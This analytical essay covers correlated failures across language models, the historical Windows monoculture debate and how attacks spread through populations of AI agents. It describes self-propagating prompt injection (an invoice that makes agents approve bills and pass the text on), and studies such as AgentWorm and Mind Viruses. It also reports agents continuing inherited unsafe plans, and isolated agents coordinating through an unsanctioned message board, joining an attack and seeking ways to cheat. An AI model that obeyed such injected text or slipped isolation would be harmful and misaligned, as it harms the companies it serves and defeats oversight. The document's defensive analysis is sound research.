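Many tasks have no single right answer, so researchers compare what the models write. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, and reported 25 of the models in detail. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between responses from each pair of models was between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Most models wrote that time is a river when asked for a metaphor about time.

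These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two responses to the same request would be even if they expressed different ideas. Responses to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe that only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for strong convergence that Schaeffer and colleagues took from the earlier study. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so this baseline explains only part of their similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river in 80 per cent of their own sample of time metaphors, confirming its popularity, along with a long tail of other images. Neither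 team collected responses from people for comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Models that write alike don't necessarily make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested which kinds of similarity predict shared mistakes. They collected responses to the hivemind requests from 38 models, which form 703 pairs, and used a file compressor to compare the texts. If two texts share patterns, the compressor can shrink them further together than separately. They repeated this with the bytes of each text in random order and removed the part of the difference that the scrambled versions explained. The remaining difference depended on how a model arranges its text rather than on which characters it uses.

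Tieman and Markou then counted how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated tests, correcting for tempting options. Pairs whose patterns differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten. The rank correlation between difference in patterns and shared wrong answers averaged −0.216 when they held capability and similarity of meaning fixed. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 for those with the most different. When they held only capability fixed, difference in meaning had a correlation of −0.019 with shared failure, which is indistinguishable from zero.

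A company that picks models because their answers read differently may therefore gain no protection against shared mistakes. The compression measure is also only a modest guide, since its correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether choosing models by this measure makes a team more reliable.

### Hard questions or common flaws?

CAPA calculates expected agreement as if a model were equally likely to get every question right. If some questions are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee argued, CAPA can therefore be above zero even when two models have nothing in common except the questions. In the earlier example, two separately built programs each failed half the time on a hard tenth of documents and never on the rest. If each document needs a yes-or-no answer, the programs agree on 95 per cent of documents, compared with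 the 90.5 per cent expected from their accuracy. Their CAPA is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

Φ(*a*θ + *d*)

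Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted θ, *d* and *a* to the answers, subtracted the predicted results from the actual ones and correlated what was left. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

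The method infers difficulty from the answers of the models under study, so a flaw that all the models share can look like difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation. Correlation among OpenAI's models emerged as they added models from other companies. Similarly, if every model in a sample misreads a credit note without a minus sign, the method classifies the note as hard, even if any bookkeeper would read it correctly.

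Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of shared mistakes. They conclude that no measurement of monoculture is neutral, because the result depends on the baseline and on which models and questions the analyst includes. Still, on the Hugging Face leaderboard they found groups of models that seemed to reflect who had made them rather than what subjects they were good at, and they took this as evidence of some monoculture. On HELM they could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or so alike that the method could not detect the similarity.

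*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a more extreme result: the median CAPA across pairs of models was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. The working paper has not been peer reviewed and lists a bot as co-author. Its data covered 395 models and 27,842 questions, but only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs had enough answers in common to qualify.

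The two figures measure different things. CAPA measures how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy predicts, while the second figure is a correlation between right-or-wrong results after a statistical adjustment. Part of the drop may come from this change of measure. The example with a CAPA of 0.47 shows that difficulty alone could produce a score of this size, but not that it did. Zinner also ran ten models on 1,500 new questions and found a small positive dependence of 0.068 after the adjustment, so some shared failure remained.

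*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested models as judges choosing the better of two responses. On one set of responses, the errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models from Google. The correlation among the leading models barely changed when the researchers adjusted for difficulty, which they estimated from a separate group of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Using a separate group makes the design stronger, because a flaw found only in the leading models cannot be mistaken for difficulty. However, the experiment does not identify what the leading models have in common, and judging responses is a narrow task.

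### Voting and buying

Every joint failure harms those who rely on a vote, whatever caused it. The supplier receives the wrong payment whether three models failed because the document was hard or because they had learned from the same web pages. The relevant figure for a vote is therefore the unadjusted rate of joint failure on the company's own documents.

The average correlation between pairs of models can badly understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models. On a mixed set of 480 questions, all 15 got the same 16 wrong, or 3.3 per cent. The average correlation between pairs was 0.46, and a standard statistical model with that correlation predicted that all 15 would fail on 0.11 per cent of questions, or less than one question in the set. On 200 harder questions, all 15 failed on 3 per cent, against a prediction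 of 0.5 per cent. The gap persisted with only one model from each developer. The counts are small, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a failure of all 15 models, but the direction of the result matches the earlier example of the handwritten notes and faxes.

A company deciding whether to add a second supplier should compare the new model with a second copy of the one it already has. With the correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, two copies of one model are equivalent to 2 / 1.68, or about 1.2, independent agents, and two different models are equivalent to 2 / 1.40, or about 1.4, so the second supplier brings a small gain.

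Adjusting for difficulty helps the company decide what to do about the remaining correlation of 0.40. If it comes from hard documents, another competent model would probably get them wrong too, and the company would do better to ask its suppliers for clearer documents or send the doubtful ones to a clerk. If much of the correlation remains after the adjustment, a model with a different history might avoid the mistakes. None of these studies measures how well a second model supplier protects against outages, which doesn't depend on whether the models make the same mistakes.

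### Which models fail separately?

The developer is a poor predictor of which models make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 points on HELM. Sharing a base architecture raised it by a further 8 points on Hugging Face. Zinner grouped models by the questions they failed and found that the groups matched developers barely better than chance. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

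Models from different companies can also be closely related. On HELM, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, and a buyer who measured diversity by counting suppliers would have counted them separately.

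Models of similar size agree somewhat more on their wrong answers. On HELM, accuracy predicts this agreement better than size does. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often if each was one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points, slightly less than sharing a developer did.

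The most independent pairs in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* combined a leading model with an open-weight one, and their errors correlated at only 0.07. A low correlation may partly reflect a difference in quality. If one model is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, their error correlation cannot exceed 0.35, even if the weaker model fails on every document that the stronger one misses. A pairing is also less useful in a vote if one model is much weaker, because that model would add many errors of its own.

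It is less certain that correlation is rising over time than the leaderboard results suggest. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both infer a trend from the finding that more accurate models are more alike. But their main comparisons sort models by accuracy rather than release date, and their baselines ignore differences in difficulty between questions. As models improve, they may solve the easy questions first and still miss the same hard ones, which would raise the correlation without making the models any more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* makes it harder to attribute all of the correlation to difficulty, but its results come from a single point in time, so they can't show a trend.

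Joint failures can become less common even as the correlation between models' errors rises. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 per cent of documents, with an error correlation of 0.3. Both fail on 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088, or 8.8 per cent of documents. If their error rates fall to 5 per cent while the correlation doubles to 0.6, both fail on only 3.1 per cent. But the chance that one model is wrong when the other is wrong rises from 44 to 62 per cent, so a company using the second model to check the first would catch a smaller share of the first model's mistakes.

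## Does a mixed population stop attacks and faults from spreading?

An attack can pass from one agent to the next, unlike a misread credit note. Suppose a dishonest supplier sends an invoice containing text that makes an agent approve all of the supplier's bills and repeat the text to the other agents in the buying group. Every agent that obeys becomes a new source of the attack. If the text works on only one model, a group that uses several models might stop the attack early. Security specialists argued about the same idea in the 2000s, in relation to computers running Microsoft Windows.

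### The argument over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report by seven specialists, described the risks of Microsoft's dominance. Its lead author, Dan Geer, restated the case in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), an exchange in a security magazine. He argued that only two kinds of risk matter to a whole country. The first is an attack on something unique and essential, such as the network that settles payments between American banks. A government can reduce that risk by paying for backups and layers of defence. The second is cascade failure, in which each computer that falls to an attack begins attacking others. Cascades spread most easily when all the computers are identical, because an attack that works on one will work on the others. Geer believed the only remedy for cascade failure was a mixture of platforms.

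Dave Aucsmith replied in the same article that diversity costs money. Companies standardise their computers to make them cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and a company with two platforms has to develop its own applications for both. He pointed out that an airline doesn't buy as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. He also used Geer's biological comparison to defend standardisation. Living things vary in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry, and computers can likewise have different firewalls and antivirus programs behind standard interfaces.

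Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he found three flaws in its argument. First, computers with the same operating system are less alike than the report assumed. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because the rest had different firewalls, antivirus programs, settings or updates. Second, the report played down the cost of expertise. In Schneier's view, one operating system that experts have locked down is far safer than two that less expert staff look after. Third, a company that buys two operating systems gets little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers from blight. He wrote that "two is little better than one" and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts.

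Schneier's figures for the Storm worm partly support Geer. Differences between computers protected most of the possible victims, even though nobody had planned those differences as a defence. The disagreement is mostly about whether a company should pay for more diversity.

In *monoculture on the back of the envelope* (2005), Geer described two defensible policies: embracing a monoculture because identical machines allow consistent management, or avoiding one in order to survive. His main numerical evidence was a simulation by Sean Gorman and colleagues at George Mason University, in which the danger rose sharply once a single platform made up 43 per cent of the machines that communicate with one another.

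In ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*, Geer later looked to honeybees for a compromise. He describes an experiment that compared colonies whose queens had mated once with colonies whose queens had mated with many males. Having many fathers made the workers genetically diverse. Both kinds of colony were equally likely to catch a disease, but the diverse colonies resisted its effects much better. All the workers still use the same chemical signals, so a diverse colony needs no translation. Geer admits that the comparison with computers is speculative.

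### Configuration, technology and trust

Whether sameness helps or hurts depends partly on the kind of attack. In 2007, when the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers, experts held a workshop on the security risks. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), the resulting report by Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, divides attacks by whose mistake makes them possible.

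A configuration attack exploits a mistake by an administrator or user, such as choosing a bad setting or installing an unsafe program. A monoculture helps here, because experts can work out one good configuration and apply it everywhere. If every machine is different, someone will almost certainly set one up badly. The equivalent mistake in the buying group would be to give an agent permission to change suppliers' bank details when it only needs to read them. Five companies with the same agent could pay one specialist to check the permissions for all of them.

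A technology attack exploits an error in the software. Changing the settings doesn't remove the error, and in a monoculture every machine has it, so one successful attack can be repeated on all of them. Text that exploits how a particular model reads instructions is a technology attack.

A trust attack exploits the assumption that another machine is honest. Birman and Schneider argue that diversity makes these attacks easier, because a mix of machines gives an attacker more flaws to choose from and one is enough to get in. Machines inside an organisation usually trust one another more than they trust outsiders, so the attacker can then use the compromised machine to reach the others.

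Whether using different models limits the damage from an attack depends on how much the agents trust each other. Suppose each model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a flaw that a certain attacker can exploit. If all five companies use one model, the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of taking over all five agents. If they use five different models with independent flaws, the chance of the attacker taking over at least one agent is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, but the chance of taking over all five is only one in 100,000. The average number of agents lost is the same in both cases. If every agent does whatever the others ask, however, taking over one is enough to control the group, so using five models raises the chance of total loss from 10 to 41 per cent.

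Against trust attacks, Birman and Schneider recommended giving each machine only the permissions it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one gains little power over the rest. They believed configuration attacks were the most common kind, so they recommended that the Air Force go ahead with its monoculture and add protection against technology attacks. They had no data on how common each kind was, and they expected attackers to turn to technology and trust attacks once the easy configuration mistakes were gone.

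Agents can spread harm by trusting shared information, even when no attacker controls them. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a study of AI agents in finance, describes how agents that work correctly can amplify false information that a compromised agent has put in a shared place. If one agent in the buying group enters a false bank account for a supplier in a common register, the other four may pay into it, as their instructions require. Using a different model for each of the five agents would not help unless one of them had a reason to doubt the register.

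### Random differences between copies

Birman and Schneider proposed defending against technology attacks with artificial diversity, in which a tool makes random changes to each copy of a program without affecting what the program does. For example, it can move the program's data to different places in memory. Many attacks rely on such details. An attack that overwrites a particular memory address, for instance, misses its target on a rearranged copy. A company can therefore buy one product, train its staff once and still have copies that differ in ways that matter to an attacker. Windows Vista already rearranged the operating system's memory in this way.

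Even when the random changes make an attack miss its target, the program usually crashes. One workshop speaker reported that the attacker's code typically stops after two to four instructions. The attacker doesn't get control or steal data, but the user loses the program, which is a good trade-off for a word processor but not for a system that must never stop. The defence can also fail if an attacker guesses the arrangement or learns it from the records a crash leaves behind. It cannot help if the flaw is in what the program is meant to do, since the random changes preserve that.

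The CrowdStrike outage shows that a fault can reach millions of machines without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike, the update made the software read beyond the end of an area of memory, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and other large organisations. Customers' Mac and Linux machines kept working.

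Rearranging memory would not have reliably prevented the outage, because every copy still contained the faulty logic, and the crash itself was the harm. The case also complicates Aucsmith's suggestion that varied defences can make up for standard platforms, because the machines all shared the defence that failed. If each company had used a different security product on some of its machines, those machines would have kept running. Sending the update to a few machines first would have been a cheaper remedy, and CrowdStrike said afterwards that it would release such updates in stages. Similarly, a company that moves one agent to a new model version and waits a week before moving the others gets some of the protection of diversity without a second supplier.

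Every machine received the faulty update directly from one source, so the fault didn't spread from machine to machine. Attacks that pass between agents need a different analysis.

### How far an attack gets

Epidemiologists describe contagion with a reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infected person causes. An outbreak tends to grow if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Let R₀ be the reproduction number of an attack in a population where every agent is as vulnerable as the type the attacker targeted.

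Now divide the population into *m* equally common types. Agents meet at random, so a share 1/*m* of the agents that an infected agent contacts are of the targeted type. The remaining share, 1 − 1/*m*, are of other types. Let *t* be the chance that the attack works on another type, relative to its chance on the targeted type. The reproduction number becomes

R = R₀ × (1/*m* + (1 − 1/*m*) × *t*)

With R₀ = 4 and four types, R is 4 × 0.25 = 1 if the attack never carries over to other types (*t* = 0), which puts the outbreak on the border between growing and dying out. If the attack works half as well on the other types (*t* = 0.5), R is 4 × (0.25 + 0.375) = 2.5, and the outbreak grows quickly.

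A standard epidemic equation also gives the share of a large population that such an outbreak would eventually infect, if every infected agent is later cleaned up and cannot be infected again.

| Number of types | R if *t* = 0 | Agents reached | R if *t* = 0.5 | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 4 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | 3 | 90% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15% | 2.67 | 87% |
| 4 | 1 | almost none | 2.5 | 86% |

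Schneier's remark that two types are little better than one is too pessimistic for attacks that don't carry over from one type to another. A second type does not stop such an outbreak, but it more than halves the damage, because half the population is immune and the other half has fewer infected neighbours. If the attack carries over half the time, Schneier is right, and even a fourth type hardly helps.

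Adding types cannot push R below R₀ × *t*. With R₀ = 4, keeping R below 1 takes more than four types if *t* is 0, more than six if *t* is 0.1 and more than 16 if *t* is 0.2. Once *t* reaches 0.25, no number of types is enough. A company deciding whether to add a fifth model should therefore find out how well attacks carry over between the four it has.

In this model, if a platform has a share *s* of the population and attacks on it never carry over to other platforms, R is R₀ × *s*, which passes 1 when *s* passes 1/R₀. Gorman's threshold of 43 per cent therefore corresponds to an R₀ of about 2.3. For a faster attack with an R₀ of 4, the threshold would be 25 per cent, so 43 per cent is not a safe limit for every network.

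Real attackers don't choose a type at random. Freedom to Tinker's *Monoculture* (2004) points out that common products attract more attacks and also let them spread faster. An attacker could also prepare a separate attack for each type and release them all together, which would bring R back to R₀. The extra work this takes depends on how different the types really are.

Agents also do not meet at random. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), agents infected early on each infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, but about 53 per cent of infected agents infected nobody, and the most active 20 per cent caused 69 per cent of the infections. The three largest spreaders were each the agent whose output the most others read. If real groups of agents are similar, which model runs the few widely read agents matters more than the total number of models. In the buying group, one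 such agent might be the one that keeps the shared list of approved invoices.

Companies can also lower R by letting each agent contact fewer others. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* treats R as the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of infection at each contact, so halving either has the same effect. The study warns that a monoculture removes variation in the chance of infection that would otherwise slow an outbreak. But when contacts are random, R at the start of an outbreak depends on the average chance of infection, so variation helps at that stage only if it lowers the average.

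### Do attacks on one model work on another?

For computer worms, *t* was usually close to zero, since code written for Windows would not run on a Mac. AI agents have less of this protection because they all read ordinary language. If one model can understand an instruction, so can the others, and whether they obey it depends on their training.

*AgentWorm* (2026), which tested a self-propagating attack on different models, gives a rough idea of the size of *t*. The attack succeeded 84 per cent of the time on the most compliant model, Minimax-M2.5, and 40 per cent of the time on the most cautious, Kimi-K2.5. The paper assumes that each agent contacts five others per round, so it estimates that an infected agent would infect 4.2 others per round at the first rate and 2 at the second. Taking Minimax as the target and Kimi as the other type gives a *t* of 0.40 / 0.84, or about 0.48.

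If half the agents ran Kimi and half ran Minimax, an infected agent would infect 5 × 0.62, or 3.1, others per round. That is fewer than in an all-Minimax population but more than in an all-Kimi one. A mixture protects a population only if the models have different weaknesses. When one model is simply more resistant than the other, using it everywhere is safer, which is Schneier's argument for a single well-defended system.

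Even a reproduction number of 2 led to widespread infection in AgentWorm's model, which assumes that each infected agent has a 5 per cent chance of being cleaned up each round and can then be infected again. In the long run, about 95 per cent of the Kimi agents would be infected at any time, and the same formula gives about 97 per cent for Minimax. Halving the infection rate would slow the outbreak but make little difference to its eventual size unless agents were also cleaned up much faster. These figures are projections based on measured success rates and an assumed five contacts.

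*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested spread more directly. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, gave one agent a belief or an instruction and the aim of passing it on. They then checked whether other agents adopted it, first in teams of six working on a software project and then in long chains of agents that met in pairs. They used an automatic search to find wordings that spread well.

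Harmful ideas spread less easily than harmless ones. An ideology of AI supremacy spread much less easily than enthusiasm for whales, and the differences between models were large. The ideology spread among six-agent teams running DeepSeek V3.2, a Qwen model or Gemini 3 Flash, but not among teams running GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the chains, the researchers also tried instructions to carry out actions, some of them destructive. They developed these mostly against Haiku, the targeted type. The instructions usually worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash too, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, so *t* was close to 1 for those models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from Anthropic like Haiku, was immune, so its *t* was zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant. As with ordinary errors, a shared developer was a poor predictor of which models would fail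 together. GPT-5.4 resisted the harmful ideology but not the harmful actions, so *t* depends on the content of the attack as well as on the pair of models.

Sonnet's immunity is not really evidence for diversity. The researchers also failed to develop instructions that worked specifically on Sonnet, even for harmless actions. Sonnet agents would protect a mixed population by not passing the attack on, but a population made up only of Sonnet agents would be safer still, at least until somebody finds an attack that works on them. Better evidence for diversity would come from two models that each resist the attacks that work on the other. Neither AgentWorm's success rates nor the results for Haiku and Sonnet show such a pair.

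Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried something close to artificial diversity by giving agents random personalities, including a pirate and a Zen master, while keeping the underlying model the same. This did not protect the agents from the harmful actions, and one replied in pirate language to accept the instructions. Randomizing memory protects software because the attacks depend on memory addresses, but an instruction in plain English doesn't depend on the agent's personality.

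A short warning about self-spreading ideas worked much better. It gave agents almost complete immunity, even when the researchers searched for wordings that would get past it. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the instructions. A group with one model and one standard prompt could add such a warning to every agent in a few minutes. Geer had listed this kind of consistent management among the advantages of a monoculture. However, the warning may not protect against attacks that don't look like self-spreading ideas.

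There are other reasons for caution about the high carry-over. The same search found no successful attacks in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts diluted the message. Ideas also changed as agents reworded them. For example, a message about American dominance gradually became one about the computer system the agents ran on. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that ideas would find it harder to survive intact in a more varied population. The formula for R leaves out this possible benefit of diversity.

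An agent may also adopt a harmful plan without another agent trying to persuade it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent takes over unsafe work that another agent seems to have begun. Across 20 scenarios and four agent set-ups, agents took prohibited actions in 0 to 5 per cent of normal tasks. When they inherited a task with the unsafe plan already under way, the rate rose to between 40 and 95 per cent. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they were asked directly for the same harmful result.

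A modified Qwen model wrote the unsafe beginnings, and even the most resistant of the four set-ups continued them 40 per cent of the time. A mix of these set-ups would therefore still contain many agents that accept a bad plan. The test also shows why an agent's good record on its own tasks is weak evidence that it will resist contagion. But the test used only 20 scenarios, and Wu and colleagues supplied the unsafe work themselves. They did not show an agent starting such a plan and others passing it on.

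Wu and colleagues also examined how easily information could pass between agents that were supposed to work separately. In one widely used testing tool, two agents' environments shared a network by default, so data could travel from one to the other. Turning off the connection stopped this. This isolation works against every attack that needs the connection, whatever the value of *t*, but agents that have to cooperate cannot be completely isolated.

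Isolation also failed in a real case in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. The experiments involved several models. METR reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that a mistake had made impossible.

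### Traits that pass through training data

One form of transmission between models seems to depend heavily on a shared base model. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025 and called it subliminal learning, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their experiment. For example, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, which contained no references to cats. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats as well.

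Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when their base models differed. They attribute this to traces of the teacher's internal settings in the numbers. A student that starts from the same settings moves towards the teacher as it learns to imitate the numbers, and so also picks up the teacher's other habits. For a student with a different base, the same traces have no particular connection with cats. In the spread model, this means *t* is close to zero between different bases.

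Later work makes the effect look less general. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect and found that preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals. But the effect was much larger in Qwen models than in Google's Gemma, and nearly absent in Ministral, so sharing a base model does not guarantee transmission. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original network unchanged. If that is correct, transmission depends on how a company trains its agents as well as on which base model it chooses.

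Agents do not normally retrain on the messages they receive, so subliminal learning would not spread a habit through the buying group's daily traffic. It could matter if the five companies pooled their agents' records and used them to tune the next version. Suppose one agent had acquired a habit of favouring a certain supplier. Even if the companies tried to remove every record that mentioned the supplier, new agents built on the same base model might still pick up the habit. Agents built on a different base model probably would not, though they could still learn it from any openly biased approvals the companies missed.

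## What is lost when systems translate each other's messages?

Companies that run different systems need a translator wherever two of those systems exchange messages. The translator is usually a program that applies a mapping, a set of rules for turning one system's fields into another's. To build the mapping, someone has to find out what each field means to the people who use it. Running the translator takes time and computing power for every message, and someone has to revise the mapping when either company changes its format. The translator also makes errors, and people have to find and repair them or accept the consequences.

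Maintaining a mapping between two companies' message formats can soon take more work than building it. Suppose a programmer needs five days to build the mapping and one day to revise it each time a format changes. If each company changes its format twice a year, upkeep takes four days a year, and the total passes the original five days before the end of the second year. Running the mapping costs almost nothing if fixed rules do the job, and more if a person or a language model has to read each message. Errors are the hardest part to budget for, because many go unnoticed until a payment goes wrong.

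### Ten systems and 45 mappings

If *n* systems translate each other's messages directly, every pair needs its own two-way mapping, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If the systems agree on a common format instead, each needs only one two-way mapping, between its own format and the common one.

| Systems | Direct mappings | Mappings to a common format | Direct mappings to revise when one system changes |
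|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 9 |

With a common format, a change in one system requires only one revision. If the buying group grew to ten companies, direct translation would take 225 days to build and 180 days a year to maintain, at the rates assumed above. A common format would take 50 days to build and 20 days a year to maintain. The group would also have to spend time agreeing on the format, and make ten revisions whenever the format itself changed.

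A common format can carry only the distinctions its designers provided for. Suppose companies A and B both record how much of a bill they are holding back until the goods pass inspection, but the common format has a single field for the amount due. A's translator has to drop the amount held back, and the matching field in B's system stays empty. A direct mapping between A and B would have preserved that amount. The designers could add a field, but then all ten companies would have to revise their mappings, including those that never hold anything back. Each message also goes through two translations instead of one, and either can lose information.

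### Ten handoffs

Losses accumulate when a message passes through several agents. Suppose an order includes the instruction "do not pay before inspection", and each agent keeps this detail 98 per cent of the time when passing the order on. If the losses are independent, the chance that the detail survives ten handoffs is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. It would be 90 per cent if each agent kept the detail 99 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent if each kept it 95 per cent of the time. At the original 98 per cent, an order with five such details would arrive complete after ten handoffs only 36 per cent of the time.

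Correlated errors, which make a vote less reliable, can reduce the losses along a chain. If every agent drops the same kind of detail, such as notes in a foreign language, then whatever survives the first handoff will probably survive the rest, and the share that reaches the end stays close to 98 per cent. Ten copies of one agent may therefore lose less than ten different but equally careful agents. The losses would be less evenly spread, though, because a supplier who writes in a foreign language would be ignored every time.

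The calculation also assumes that no agent corrects translation errors. An agent that notices an empty field can ask for the missing detail, and if the original order is sent with the message, the last agent can read it directly. Neither remedy helps much with a difference in meaning, because the receiver has no reason to suspect one.

### A discount of 20

Suppose two companies use the same schema for invoices, with a field called "discount" that must contain a number from 0 to 100. The first company records discounts as percentages and the second in dollars. The first sends an invoice for $5,000 with the entry "discount: 20", meaning 20 per cent, so $4,000 is due. The second deducts $20 and pays $4,980.

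As with the two readings of "deadline", every syntax check passes. A test message might not reveal the problem either. If the programmers test with an invoice for 100 dollars, 20 per cent and 20 dollars are the same amount, so both systems will show 80 dollars to pay. Renaming the field "discount in per cent" would help, but only if everyone who fills it in reads the name. A more dependable check is for the sender to include the final total and the receiver to recalculate it. The recalculated total would be 980 dollars higher than the one sent, and the receiver could stop the payment.

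### The Mars Climate Orbiter

In September 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter after an error of this kind. The spacecraft used spinning wheels to control its orientation and occasionally fired small thrusters to remove the momentum that built up in them. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the size of the push and wrote it to a file, which the navigators' software used to work out the trajectory.

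According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for the file required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so when the program wrote 1, the navigators' software treated a push of 4.45 newton-seconds as 1 newton-second.

Each error was small, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. The navigators planned the last course correction so that the orbiter would first pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Over the following week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and about an hour before arrival to as low as 110. The orbiter could survive at 80 kilometres, but when engineers repeated the calculation with the correct units after the loss, they got 57.

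Earlier format errors had made the file unusable for the first four months of the flight, so the navigators knew about them and engineers fixed them. The navigators began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week they could see that something was wrong with the numbers, but they did not find the cause. Most of each push was at right angles to the line between the spacecraft and Earth, so measurements of the radio signal could not show that part directly. The mismatch of units was discovered on 29 September, six days after the loss.

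*Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an early statement from JPL, which managed the mission, described one team using English units and another using metric. NASA's board traced the error more precisely, to one program on the ground. The wrong unit doesn't explain the loss by itself, because the board also listed eight contributing causes, including too few navigators, poor training and concerns that people raised by e-mail instead of through the formal procedure.

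Agreeing on a definition was not enough in this case, because the specification was clear but the program didn't follow it. NASA's board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. The spacecraft's own software did the same calculation in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't know this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing those results with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error. The mission had one correct and one incorrect implementation of the same calculation, but this gave no protection because nobody compared them.

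### Agreeing on meanings in advance

In the 1990s, researchers working on software agents tried to fix the meaning of messages before agents sent them. Their first practical language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. It drew on the philosophy of speech acts, which treats saying something as a way of doing something. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "The window is open", which can be a statement of fact, a request to close the window or a warning about the cold. A KQML message removes this ambiguity with a label, called a performative, that states the sender's purpose. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) explains that an agent uses "tell" to change what the receiver believes and "achieve" to change the receiver's goals.

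The performative doesn't define the words in the message. KQML has a separate field for naming an ontology that does, according to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025). An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines a domain's terms and how they relate to one another. The buying group's ontology could define "discount" as a percentage of the price before tax, and that definition would apply to every message that named the ontology.

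The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) began work on a successor in 1996. Its paper *FIPA* describes the aim as moving the burden of interoperability from programmers to their programs. FIPA's language, FIPA-ACL, attached two formal conditions to each performative: what must be true before an agent may send the message, and what effect the agent intends. Many of these conditions concerned the agent's beliefs, which nobody outside the agent could check.

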